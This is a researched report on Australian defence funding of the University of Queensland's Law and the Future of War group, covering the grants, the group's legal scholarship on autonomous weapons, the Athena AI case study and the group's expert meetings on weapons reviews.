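# Australian defence funding of the Law and the Future of War research group at the University of Queensland

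## How did Australian defence money reach the group?

Rain Liivoja, a professor at the University of Queensland (UQ) law school in Brisbane, leads the school's Law and the Future of War research group. Its members study where law restrains new military technology, where it supports it and where it does not address it. They concentrate on autonomy, the ability of a military vehicle, system or weapon to perform some function without a person directing it. The most disputed case is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The group's web page, *Law and the Future of War*, displays the logos of three partners: Trusted Autonomous Systems, the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW Canberra), and the Program on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies.

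Trusted Autonomous Systems, whose full name was then the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (the TAS centre), was also the group's main known funder from 2019 to 2024. The company developed autonomous military technology with money from the Queensland government and from the federal government through the Department of Defence ("Defence" here means the department together with the Australian Defence Force). Defence paid the company from its Next Generation Technologies Fund, and the company paid for a joint programme on ethics and law that UQ and UNSW Canberra ran.

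### The company in the middle

Australia has set up Cooperative Research Centres since 1990. They are fixed-term, government-supported partnerships in which companies, universities and public research agencies work on a shared problem. In the late 2010s Defence adapted the model to its own needs, giving itself a good deal of control at the start. According to *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, a brochure from the Defence Science and Technology Group (Defence's research arm), Defence chooses the research field before a centre exists. The minister then names a chair and sets the maximum grant. The chair recruits founding participants and submits a plan, which the minister accepts or rejects. If the minister accepts it, the founders form a company limited by guarantee (a company with members instead of shareholders), which signs a grant agreement with the federal government.

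After that, the company's board approves the projects and decides who takes part in them. A university group funded this way therefore answers to the board and not directly to Defence. But the board may approve only projects that fit the centre's agreed goals, and Defence evaluates the centre against those goals every year.

Defence paid the TAS centre's federal grant and, through its research arm, was also a founding member. The other founders were BAE Systems Australia, part of one of the world's largest arms companies; DefendTex, an Australian weapons firm; and RMIT University in Melbourne. Christopher Pyne, then Minister for Defence Industry, announced the company's formation on 18 December 2017 and formally launched it on 23 May 2018 in Brisbane, where it had its headquarters. At the launch, the Australian Department of Defence (2018) said the company's purpose was to deliver "game-changing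 autonomous technologies to Defence".

The centre's first three projects went to large arms companies: BAE Systems on land, Thales Australia at sea and Lockheed Martin in the air. UQ had no part in them. The Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017) lists companies and universities by project and includes UQ only at the end, among the "potential" partners. The lawyers joined after other people had founded the centre and decided its purpose and first weapons-related work.

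The centre ran 23 projects in total. Defence Connect described several of them in an article that reads as promotion for the centre. Thales worked on teams of robotic vessels that clear sea mines. BAE Systems developed software that lets several uncrewed ground vehicles operate at once while identifying and evading threats. Two small firms, Skyborne Technologies and Cyborg Dynamics, produced Athena AI, which uses computer vision to support military decisions and has since won orders in Australia and allied countries. A participant sheet from Trusted Autonomous Systems names Boeing as another large contractor and lists eleven universities, including UQ and UNSW.

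Lawyers and engineers did work together within this structure. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) wrote a case study of how Athena AI came about. Four of its six authors worked for the TAS centre, one worked for Athena AI, and the sixth was Liivoja.

### The federal grant

The Defence Science and Technology Group administered the Next Generation Technologies Fund, a ten-year Defence programme for early research. Defence expected to spend $100–150 million of the fund on Cooperative Research Centres. The first of these, the TAS centre, received $50 million. Queensland matched that amount, partly in cash and partly in kind (contributions such as staff time or facilities).

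The federal half is on the government's public register of grants. The Australian Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020) has these details:

- The recipient was Defence CRC Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) Limited.
- Defence approved the grant on 14 December 2017, four days before Pyne's announcement.
- The grant ran from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024.
- Its value was $55 million, including goods and services tax (GST) where that applied.
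- The selection process was "closed non-competitive".

The $55 million value almost certainly refers to the same grant as the $50 million that ministers and newspapers cited, with GST included. GST in Australia is 10%, and $55 million divided by 1.1 is $50 million. The entry's history supports this, because Defence first published it with a value of $50 million, on 22 May 2020, more than two years after the grant began, and corrected the value to $55 million three days later. The brochure's figure of $8 million a year also fits, since it comes to $50 million over the grant's six and a quarter years.

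"Closed non-competitive" means that Defence did not invite rival bids, because under the scheme the minister's chosen chair sets up a company to receive the grant. The label applies only to the choice of the company, not to how the TAS centre picked UQ and UNSW Canberra for its work on ethics and law. The scheme's rules required the board to invite participants and consider applications. No public account of a competition for this work has been found.

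The register doesn't show where the money went next, because it covers what departments grant and not what the recipients pass on. The purpose given for this grant is a general passage about next-generation technologies that doesn't mention law or ethics. More detail is available for a smaller grant. In 2020 Defence awarded UNSW $610,277.97 for research by Jai Galliott on cultural attitudes to autonomy and "human-machine teams" in the Indo-Pacific. Galliott is the UNSW Canberra academic who co-led the ethics and law programme. Because Defence paid the university directly, the Australian Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020) lists the researcher, subject, dates and exact sum, and records an open competition. This was a separate grant, and nothing suggests that any of it went to UQ. No comparable public entry has turned up for the much larger sum that went through the TAS centre.

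*Degrees of Defence* (Stanley 2025), a report for the campaign group SafeGround, found it almost impossible to get a true picture of defence-industry money in Australian universities because no central public database exists. SafeGround opposes autonomous weapons and so has an interest in this finding, but this grant was also hard to trace.

### The $9 million programme

UQ announced the Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems on 1 March 2019. The university's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) valued it at $9 million and called it the world's biggest investment in understanding the social dimension of military robotics. Liivoja and Galliott were to jointly lead the programme, which would study what law and ethics require of autonomous military systems and how autonomy might help armed forces comply with the law.

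Galliott was an unusual choice of partner because he had once signed an open letter calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and had supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty against them. He changed his mind in 2015. By 2019 he believed that a ban would never happen and that ethicists would do more good by working with the people who build the systems. His former allies protested against this position when UQ announced the programme.

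The money went to this programme, not to the group by name, but the two are closely tied. Liivoja led both, and the group lists the TAS centre and UNSW Canberra as partners. The law school's version of the announcement, *Man meets machine in Australian-first* (University of Queensland, 2019), ends with a link to the group's page.

The universities contributed a good part of the $9 million. Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons* reported that UQ and UNSW Canberra were putting in $3.5 million between them. That leaves about $5.5 million from the TAS centre, but because $9 million is a round number, the evidence supports only "more than $5 million". UQ's announcement mentions no source other than the TAS centre and the Next Generation Technologies Fund, so someone who read only that would think all the money came from Defence.

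| | Amount | Share of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, through the TAS centre | about $5.5 million | about 61% |
| UQ and UNSW Canberra together | $3.5 million | about 39% |
| Programme as announced | $9 million | 100% |

The $5.5 million was a modest outlay for the TAS centre, about 11% of its $50 million federal grant and between 5% and 6% of its combined federal and Queensland backing. It was still a large sum for a research group in a law school, even after being split with Canberra.

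No figure for UQ's share of the money has come to light. UQ's project page and grant listing for the programme both name the TAS centre as funder but give no sum. UNSW refers to a "multi-million-dollar" programme and, separately, to a $1 million study of the ethics and law of trusted autonomous systems, but it is unclear whether that study was part of the programme or an addition to it. An even split between the partners would give UQ about $2.75 million of Defence money, though there is no particular reason to think the split was even.

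It is also unclear whether the universities' $3.5 million was cash or staff time. Computerworld did not report this, and neither university appears to have published it. Staff time is quite possible, because partners in Cooperative Research Centres often contribute in kind, as Queensland did in part. If the universities paid cash, Defence supplied about three-fifths of the programme's budget. If they counted the salaries of academics already on their payrolls, Defence may have supplied nearly all of the new money, including any spent on hiring.

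Sources disagree on how long the programme ran. In 2019, UQ and Computerworld gave its length as five years. Circus Bazaar's *The circulation of power and ethics in AI, robotics, and autonomy research*, a critical magazine essay, gives six years and cites a page that the TAS centre published in 2021. The University of Queensland's project page, *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, lists the programme as running from January 2019 to June 2024, the same month the federal grant ended. That is five and a half years, so the other figures may just be rounded. The project page is the best source to use because it gives months.

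Queensland paid for half of the TAS centre, but the money for the ethics and law programme very probably came from Defence. Besides its 23 projects, the centre ran two "common-good activities", which served the whole field instead of one company's product. According to Defence Connect, Defence's Next Generation Technologies Fund paid for six of the projects and one of the activities. The article does not identify the activity, but it was very probably the ethics and law programme. UQ's announcement said the programme's funding came from that fund, and the TAS centre's 2021 page, as Circus Bazaar cites it, had the title "TASDCRC Activity on Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems". The other activity was probably the centre's work on assurance, which means showing that an autonomous system is safe enough to operate. The centre's participant sheet lists "Ethics & Law" and "Assurance of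 Autonomy" together as support it offered to projects.

### After June 2024

The scheme's rules allowed a centre one extension of up to three years. The register lists no extension for this grant, which ended on 30 June 2024. About six years after the launch, the centre's chief executive, Glen Schafer, told Defence Connect that he hoped the centre could "continue to play a role", and described some of its products as a legacy.

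The company outlasted the grant. It dropped "Defence CRC" from its name at some point, and an undated Queensland Government directory entry, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, lists it as a partner of the state with between 20 and 100 research staff. Defence IQ's *Glen Schafer* listed Schafer as the company's chief executive for a conference that opened on Tuesday 11 November, which matches the 2025 calendar.

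It is less clear whether the company is still operating in late 2026. The Queensland Government's guide to the state's main organisations in the field, *Autonomous and uncrewed systems*, last updated in August 2026, does not list it. The company may have closed, or the guide may just be selective. No closure notice has been found, nor any sign of new federal money on the scale of the first grant.

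Defence has turned to a new kind of partnership with universities and industry, the Defence Research Centre. Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026) reported in August that the first centre will work on energy for military operations and that Defence will choose its lead partner by competition.

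## What did the money pay for, and who else funded the group?

Judging by what the group published, the ethics and law programme's money at UQ went mostly into legal scholarship. Research fellows wrote most of it, on subjects ranging from the legal status of crewless ships to who should pay when an autonomous system does harm. Liivoja also helped write the case study of Athena AI, the military decision aid. His UQ profile lists only two other grants, both from a non-defence Swiss fellowship, and both have ended.

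### The researchers and their papers

Four researchers did most of the writing. Eve Massingham and Brendan Walker-Munro were senior research fellows. Massingham wrote mainly about uncrewed aircraft and ships, while Walker-Munro, according to Startup Daily's *Brendan Walker-Munro*, worked on civil and criminal liability for autonomous weapons. Tim McFarland wrote about autonomous weapons and the regulation of autonomous military systems. Simon McKenzie, a former researcher at the International Criminal Court, was a research fellow, according to an author note at the bookseller Abbey's. The University of Queensland's *People* also lists four former research assistants, who worked for the group at various times between 2019 and 2024.

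According to Eve Massingham's author page at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, the group "receives funding from the Australian Government through" the TAS centre. The programme therefore very probably paid for at least some of these posts, but no public budget shows which ones.

The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* sorts the group's articles, book chapters and other papers by subject. Many come with a policy brief, a short summary of the paper. Leaving out workshop reports, the list breaks down like this:

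| Subject | Papers | With a policy brief | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous ships and aircraft | 6 | 4 | 2020–2023 |
| Autonomous weapons and their legal review | 5 | 4 | 2021–2023 |
| Autonomous military systems generally, mostly liability | 8 | 7 | 2022–2023 |
| Cyber operations | 2 | 1 | 2019–2021 |
| Military use of the radio spectrum | 1 | 1 | 2021 |
| Military bioscience | 5 | 0 | 2018–2022 |
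| Total | 27 | 17 | 2018–2023 |

Of the 22 papers outside bioscience, 18 have at least one of these four as an author. Liivoja wrote or co-wrote five.

The group's work on ships concerns the legal status of uncrewed vessels. Ships have a right of innocent passage through other countries' coastal waters, and warships have immunity from foreign jurisdiction. But the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew. McKenzie's *When Is a Ship a Ship?* (2020) examines how the convention applies to the uncrewed vessels that armed forces use. A 2022 article by Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie covers the legal requirement for command and what it means for autonomous platforms. These questions matter to any navy that buys robotic vessels, even if the vessels carry no weapons.

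The weapons papers are largely about legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. A 2022 paper by Damian Copeland, Liivoja and Lauren Sanders examines how useful these reviews are in addressing concerns about autonomous weapon systems. Software that keeps learning once in use makes a review much harder, because lawyers approving the weapon beforehand would have to foresee everything it might learn. A military could repeat the review in the field, but each review would have to cover whatever the weapon might learn before the next one, or the weapon could fight for a time in ways that nobody had checked. In practice, each review could only cover that much if the military limited how much the weapon can learn by itself.

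McFarland wrote about the minimum human involvement that an autonomous attack needs. Natalia Jevglevskaja and Liivoja set out humanitarian arguments for arms control in a 2021 book that Galliott co-edited.

Walker-Munro's *Do Androids Dream of a Duty of Care?* (2022) argues that Australia should have civil liability for autonomous military systems. Another of his articles explores strict liability for manufacturers, or liability without proof of fault. Such rules could expose Defence or its suppliers to claims for damages, so this part of the research was hardly designed to suit the funder. Other papers dealt with more routine legal issues for the armed forces. McKenzie, for example, wrote about the problems autonomous technology could cause the Australian Defence Force under workplace health and safety law.

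Only two of the papers are about cyber topics. McKenzie and Massingham wrote one, on legal precautions and computer systems that run on AI. Liivoja and two co-authors wrote the other, on autonomous cyber capabilities, for a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, which published it in 2019.

UQ's list has no funding notes, so it is harder to tell how many of these papers the programme paid for. Most fit the programme well in date, author and subject. The clearest exceptions are the five bioscience papers. Three came out in 2018, before the programme began, and all five fit Liivoja's Swiss fellowship better.

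The group also published workshop and meeting reports in 2023 and 2024, all co-written by Sanders. Two cover assurance for military systems that use AI and responsibility for autonomous systems. Two more summarise expert meetings on weapons reviews. Another, which went through two versions, surveys states' submissions on such reviews to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2024 Liivoja, Sanders and four colleagues made a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into Defence's annual report, and the University of Queensland published the submission.

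### Athena AI

The Athena AI case study is the closest the group's work comes to a military product. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson and colleagues acknowledge Australian Government funding through the TAS centre but don't mention the ethics and law programme, so the money may have come from the centre's separate support for Athena AI.

Athena AI is meant to help soldiers comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Its software detects non-combatants, signs of surrender or injury, and protected symbols, then alerts the operator to people and things that soldiers may not attack. It also displays the probability of blast damage and a confidence level for its classifications. The operator still decides whether to attack, so Athena AI is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon system.

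Roberson and colleagues give the example of a vehicle driving through a city. Whoever decides on the attack has to consider where the weapon will land, what it will do to the vehicle, and what harm it may cause to nearby people and buildings. All of this changes as the vehicle moves. The software is supposed to take some of that load off the operator.

The legal and ethical work began with the project in 2018, when the team made "improved ethical decision making" one of its core measures of technical performance. It drew on a paper that Galliott wrote that year with Jason Scholz of the TAS centre. A former military lawyer then wrote scenarios in which a soldier has to make a hard decision with limited intelligence. Academics, Defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios, and the team used them to plan the user interface and the rules that the software would have to follow.

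At workshops in 2019, philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human factors (how people work with machines) discussed how AI could support humanitarian law and a military's rules of engagement, and what that would look like in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts.

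The engineers also used an Open Data Institute worksheet to consider what would happen if their data were biased or the system mislabelled something. They recorded each risk in a table with an action, a responsible person and a date, and they check the table at every project milestone. Specialists from International Weapons Review helped the company prepare for the legal review that Article 36 requires. Such reviews usually come late in a purchase, when there is little room to revise the design. Starting early is probably the most useful idea in the case study, because the company can still change the product if a lawyer objects.

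Some of the project's methods went into a 2021 Defence report, also called *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which drew on a workshop with more than 100 people from 45 organisations. Scholz and Kate Devitt, another of the case study's authors, helped write the report.

The case study is much weaker as evidence that Athena AI protects civilians. It has no figures for how often the software overlooks a civilian or a surrendering soldier. That is the most worrying error, because an operator who sees no alert may assume the target is lawful. Outside tests of how people perform with the system were part of an ongoing testing programme. Roberson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the project created "a genuine ethics-focused culture", and add that the reputation it earned has brought the company more business.

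Everyone who wrote the article except Liivoja worked for the TAS centre or Athena AI, and the centre was funding his programme, so they were not well placed to be impartial. The article credits "legal researchers" from universities in general terms, so it is unclear how much of the legal work people at UQ did.

### Liivoja's other grants

The University of Queensland profile *Professor Rain Liivoja*, which includes publications as recent as October 2026, lists three past grants and no current ones. One was for the ethics and law programme. The other two came from the Branco Weiss Fellowship, a Swiss scheme for recent PhD graduates.

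The larger project was about the law on enhancing or degrading soldiers' physical and mental performance. According to the Branco Weiss Fellowship's *Rain Liivoja*, the plan was to map the relevant law, from the law of armed conflict to public health law, and identify the techniques most likely to strain it. Liivoja would then assess whether using those techniques might be illegal and propose changes where the law fell short. In one of the 2018 bioscience papers, Liivoja and Luke Chircop ask whether enhanced soldiers count as weapons, or as means or methods of warfare.

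UQ gives the dates as 2018–2021, but the fellowship is dated 2014–2019. Liivoja worked at the University of Melbourne before moving to UQ, so UQ may be counting only the part of the fellowship he held after the move, though that would not explain the later end date.

The second grant supported *Autonomy and Reciprocity*, a project on ethics in human neuroscience. The University of Queensland lists it as running from August 2019 to August 2021, with funding from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich (ETH Zurich). The amounts of the two Branco Weiss grants are not public.

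Liivoja's main project had a military subject, but the money came through ETH Zurich from the private fortune of Branco Weiss, a technology entrepreneur. Swissinfo reported when he died that Weiss had set up the fellowship, which ETH Zurich owns, to let young researchers choose their own topic and place of work. He left it an estimated 100 million Swiss francs, according to PR Newswire's *Promotion of Young Researchers Supported by Major Donation* (2012).

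Liivoja's connection with Defence is older than the TAS centre. The fellowship's page lists among his awards a 2015 research agreement between Defence and the University of Melbourne, but doesn't give its subject or value. It also lists a project from 2013 to 2016 under the Australian Research Council, the government's main civilian funder of research outside medicine.

### After June 2024

Some of the group's activity moved to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) when the federal grant ended. Liivoja is one of its directors and edits its online portal on weapons reviews. The University of Queensland law school published the group's podcast, also called *Law and the Future of War*, until July 2024, and APILS has published it since. Sanders and McKenzie edit and produce the podcast.

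Several of the group's authors also moved to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS). The institute's *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapons*, for a webinar that November, listed APILS as the affiliation of Liivoja, Sanders, Jevglevskaja and Copeland. UQ had published the reports of the 2023 and 2024 expert meetings on weapons reviews, but APILS published the third report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

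UQ's list of the group's papers and reports stops in 2024, the year the last of the former research assistants left. The paid posts appear to have ended with the grant, but no UQ statement confirming this has been found. The group still has a page at the law school, where Liivoja remains a professor and deputy dean. His later publications include a 2025 United Nations guide to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, written with Sanders and Penny Saultry. In July 2026 he and McKenzie presented a paper on decision aids in targeting, a type of software that includes Athena AI.

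It is not known who funds APILS. No funder is named in the webinar notice, the public record for the 2025 report or the institute's social media profile (Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, 2025). The Australian Government convened the 2025 meeting with APILS and may have covered some of the meeting's costs, but that would not show that it funds the institute.

Defence's Strategic Policy Grants Program would be an obvious source of new money for UQ or APILS. It funds outside research on defence policy for up to three years through an open annual competition. The Australian Department of Defence's *2025 Strategic Policy Grants Program* (2025) lists 23 grants worth up to $5.7 million in total, none of them to UQ or APILS. Neither organisation is on the 2026 list of 15 projects, which the department chose from a record 199 applications.

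The programme did fund UQ's partner in Canberra, through Galliott's separate 2020-round grant for research on human-machine teams. The Australian Department of Defence later extended that grant's end date from December 2023 to May 2024. No award to UQ's law school from the rounds before 2025 has come to light, but ruling one out would require the full lists of winners from those years.

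## How does the group describe its work with government?

The group presents itself as a source of outside expertise that helps government use autonomous technology lawfully. The University of Queensland gives the fullest version of this account in *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, an undated article inviting other organisations to work with the law school. According to the article, a small group of government and military lawyers set the laws of war fifty years ago, but "non-military experts" such as Liivoja now help to shape them. Liivoja says in the article that every discussion about arms control now draws on campaign groups, think tanks and universities, which he thinks is a good thing.

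He and Sean Watts, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, described a similar change in their introduction to Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), a set of posts on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). They wrote that legal reviews of weapons had been "the obscure province of military lawyers" until new technology brought the reviews wider attention.

The law school goes further and says the civilian experts have "a seat in the war room". That is an exaggeration, because the public evidence shows training, advice, conferences and diplomacy, and none of it shows the group helping to plan military operations.

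Liivoja says the TAS centre helps industry develop "useful gadgets" for Defence, from vessels that navigate by themselves to weapons that fire without a person pulling the trigger. He says these systems have to meet legal and ethical standards before anyone can trust them, or trust Defence with them, and the group helps to ensure that they do. The legal standards he means are the rules Australia has accepted and those it is likely to accept.

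Helping to ensure compliance is more practical than legal scholarship usually is, because it involves looking for changes that would make an unlawful weapon lawful, as well as concluding that it is unlawful. Liivoja also argues that Australia needs to invest in the technology because a relatively small force has to patrol an enormous landmass and even larger sea approaches.

The group's members distinguish their views from the government's. Massingham's author page at the Lowy Institute has a disclaimer next to the disclosure of Defence funding. The group's former University of Queensland podcast has a notice that speakers don't necessarily represent any government or defence department.

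### Two different aims

When the University of Queensland announced the ethics and law programme in 2019, Liivoja said the research aimed to clarify the legal and ethical constraints on autonomous systems and to show how autonomy "can enhance compliance with the law and with social values".

Under the first aim, researchers treat law as a limit on technology. They start with a rule and work out what it allows, which may mean that a military can't use a system, or can use it only under certain conditions. The group's work on weapons that keep learning once in use falls under this aim. The second aim is to use technology as a way of obeying the law. For instance, a machine might notice a protected symbol that a tired soldier would miss, which would be a reason to build it. Athena AI is the group's clearest example of this second approach.

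The two aims also need different evidence. Lawyers can work out much of what the law forbids by reading treaties and studying what states do. But autonomy improves compliance only if machines make fewer or less harmful mistakes than people doing the same task, and only testing can show whether they do. Liivoja was suitably cautious in 2019, saying that autonomous systems "may be more reliable than human decision-makers" in certain high-risk circumstances and so may save lives. The group has done far more for the first aim than the second. Most of its papers are legal analysis, and the Athena AI case study has no error rates.

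### Three departments and the UN

The University of Queensland says the group regularly deals with Defence, the Attorney-General's Department and the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Liivoja also trains and advises Australian decision-makers. It is unclear which officials he has trained, what he advised them on, or whether their departments paid for this work.

His most formal tie was to the foreign ministry. He was a Visiting Legal Fellow there in 2022–2023, according to *GC REAIM Expert*, a biography published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank. So for part of the ethics and law programme, he held this fellowship while leading research that Defence largely funded.

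The group also has partners outside government. The University of Queensland's *National security and defence* lists civil rights advocates, defence officials and technology experts among the people the law school works with. The group's best-documented links outside government are with the Red Cross. Liivoja is deputy chair of the Australian Red Cross's Queensland Division Council, and Massingham returned to its international humanitarian law team in late 2025.

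Liivoja also travels to Geneva twice a year for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. States hold these talks in the Group of Governmental Experts, a body under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Academics and campaigners attend too.

He has attended the talks both as an academic and as a member of a government delegation. His author note for Articles of War describes him as a past member of "academic and governmental delegations", and his HCSS biography agrees. The distinction matters because only members of a government delegation are there on behalf of a state. Neither source identifies the government or the sessions. The government is most likely Australia's, given his fellowship, but he has also worked at universities in Estonia and Finland, and no delegation list has been found that would settle the question.

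### The case for legal reviews

The group has worked most closely with government on legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Liivoja argued for these reviews in his post for the Articles of War series.

He begins with anti-personnel mines. They are simple devices, and the treaty that bans them defines them concisely, so even basic legal advice at the time of purchase may be enough to keep a state within the law. Autonomous weapons are much harder to judge, because lawyers have to examine in detail what they can do and how the military will use them, and then apply rules whose meaning for such weapons is still disputed.

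If states agreed to a new treaty that banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, or required a certain kind of human control, they would still need legal reviews to check whether a particular weapon was predictable enough or left people enough control. Liivoja therefore rejects the idea that states must choose between reviews and new rules. He argues that new rules would have a negligible effect without effective reviews.

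He acknowledges why some states were suspicious. Only a handful of countries appear to carry out reviews, fewer publish them, and each applies its own reading of international law. In the early years of the talks, the states keenest on reviews were also "dead set against" any new binding measures. Australia was a natural supporter of reviews because it opposed a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It was one of 11 countries to do so, according to *I, Killer Robot*, a commentary in The Strategist that favours Australia pursuing such weapons.

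Liivoja's argument is sound, but it shows only that new rules would need reviews, not that reviews would be enough without new rules. A government that doesn't want a treaty can still cite its reviews as a reason not to have one. Liivoja seems to accept this limit. The University of Queensland lists a 2026 article by him and Netta Goussac titled "Legal reviews of military AI: essential but insufficient".

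### Three expert meetings

Australia has convened three international meetings on the subject, and members of the group helped to write the report of each one.

| | Sydney, 28–30 March 2023 | Sydney, 16–18 April 2024 | Geneva, 10–11 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Defence | Defence's Directorate of Operations and International Law | Australian Government, with APILS |
| Chair | Unclear | Colonel Damian Copeland | Unclear |
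| Authors of the report | Goussac, Jevglevskaja, Liivoja, Sanders | Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja, Jevglevskaja, Goussac | Copeland, Liivoja |
| Publisher of the report | UQ | UQ | APILS |

The group's research shaped the first meeting, as Lauren Sanders, then a senior research fellow with the group, and Rosie Cavdarski explained in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Articles of War, 2024). The researchers went through every written submission that states had made to the UN talks since 2013, and some from other participants such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They found that positions on legal reviews had barely developed since then.

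They sorted the material into six themes, including how much states should disclose about their reviews and how independent the reviewers should be. From these they drew 18 points for the Sydney meeting to discuss. State representatives, academics and people from industry then expanded the points into a list of 30 "elements of possible good practice", which is appended to the meeting's report.

The meeting also identified problems that autonomy creates for existing review methods:

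- Reviewers may need to know much more than usual about where and how a military will use the weapon.
- A weapon or its surroundings may change during a deployment, which blurs the line between the review and the legal advice that commanders receive during operations.
- It is hard to say which modifications are big enough to require another review.

According to The Strategist, the main conclusion was that states should be more open about their reviews and share more information. This would build trust and encourage more countries to carry them out. The participants took no position on whether there should be a new treaty. They assumed that states would need reviews either way, as Liivoja also argues.

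The second meeting brought together experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Government experts spent the first day describing how their countries conduct reviews. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that the later discussion covered shared definitions, the security of the weapons, the role of industry and the need for reviewers from several disciplines. The participants also worked on the good practices, but the authors left those for a separate document.

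One purpose of the meeting was to consolidate a community of "like-minded States" and specialists. Such a group can agree more easily, but this makes the good practices limited evidence of what the rest of the world would accept.

The third meeting took place at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *Expert Meeting on Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). It again began with national presentations. Participants then considered how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting reviews. The public record for *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists contributors from the ICRC, a foreign ministry, two research and policy institutes and three universities, including UNSW.

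The reports mostly summarise discussions. The non-binding list of good practices is the closest they come to a set of recommendations. Sanders and Cavdarski hoped the list would gain authority as more states helped draft it. They described reviews as useful but no "panacea".

It is unclear who paid for the meetings. Defence probably covered the main costs in Sydney, since it was the host. The ethics and law programme probably paid for some of the work on the first two reports, because it was running when both meetings took place and the group's researchers helped write the reports. Both are inferences, and any acknowledgements in the reports would be better evidence.

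The Australian Government used the meetings in its diplomacy. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a working paper about them that Australia submitted on 23 August 2024 to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Australia also held side events during the talks and, with France, at a summit on military AI in Seoul that September, according to UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024). The meetings drew on work that the group had begun by reading states' submissions to the UN.

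### Damian Copeland's roles

Copeland, the army officer who chaired the 2024 meeting, was a colleague of the people who wrote it up. An episode of the group's podcast, Law and the Future of War, introduces him as a part-time senior research fellow with the UQ project and a serving member of the Australian Defence Force. He was also a director of International Weapons Review, the law practice that helped Athena AI's makers prepare for their legal review, though it is unclear whether he worked on that job.

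His publications show the same overlap. He wrote the 2022 paper on the usefulness of weapons reviews with Liivoja and Sanders, who both co-wrote the report of the 2024 meeting. He opened the Articles of War series under the name "Colonel Damian Copeland", arguing for reviews based on a weapon's functions. In 2025 he and Liivoja wrote the report of the Geneva meeting.

None of this was secret, and the combination is useful because few people have reviewed real weapons, and academics who write about the process can learn a lot from someone who has. The law school's account of civilian experts joining a conversation that used to belong to the military is incomplete, though. "Non-military expert" fairly describes Liivoja, but the group also included a serving officer, who chaired one of the meetings where it worked most closely with Defence.

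## Did defence funding affect the group's independence?

The defence grant steered the group towards autonomous systems, as it was meant to. There is no public evidence that the money changed the researchers' conclusions, but the public record is too limited to rule that out. The more serious worry is that their work made Defence's plans for autonomous weapons look more respectable, which could happen without any pressure on the lawyers.

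Defence funding could affect which subjects the group studied, what it concluded, and the funder's image. Evidence about one of these effects is little help in judging the others. For example, researchers may be free to reach their own conclusions on a subject the funder chose, and honest research can still improve the funder's image.

### Which questions the group studied

The three papers on the group's list that predate the ethics and law programme are all about military bioscience, the subject of Liivoja's Swiss fellowship. The papers on crewless ships and aircraft begin in 2020, a year into the programme. The funding very probably explains much of this change of subject.

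Within the new subject, the researchers addressed questions that were awkward for Defence. Besides the articles on liability, the University of Queensland lists one by Walker-Munro on whether there is a duty to disobey unlawful orders involving autonomous systems. Another, by Massingham and McKenzie, is about the "legal dangers of working together" under AUKUS, Australia's security pact with the United Kingdom and the United States.

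However, no title on the list is about arms races or whether autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. Campaigners often raise both issues, and a funder that wants autonomous systems has little reason to pay for research on either. But these are mainly questions of strategy and politics, so a group of lawyers might not have studied them even without defence funding.

Liivoja kept studying military AI and autonomous weapons after the grant ended, and all eight works that his University of Queensland profile lists for 2026 concern one or the other. He evidently thinks the subject is worth studying even without the programme's money. Five years of funding may also have made him a specialist, in which case the grant still influences what he studies.

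### The 2024 parliamentary inquiry

The best public test of the group's conclusions came in 2024, during a parliamentary inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report. The TAS centre was still funding the programme at the time. A joint committee had assigned the inquiry to its Defence Subcommittee, with AI and autonomous weapons among the main themes. According to Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23*, submissions were due by 5 February, and hearings took place in Canberra on 27 February, 1 March and 5 July. The subcommittee had finished its work by 19 November, when Parliament issued a media release (Parliament of Australia, 2024).

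Sanders, Liivoja, Walker-Munro, Sam Hartridge, Natalie Nunn and Renato Wolf wrote the group's submission. The parliamentary subcommittee summarised it in a chapter of its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The group wrote that Defence's management of AI had been "confused and convoluted" as a matter of policy. It wanted more openness from Defence about who is responsible for that policy, and more public consultation as the military's use of AI grows. It also proposed that Defence work with Australia's allies to take a more active part in regulating autonomy and autonomous weapons.

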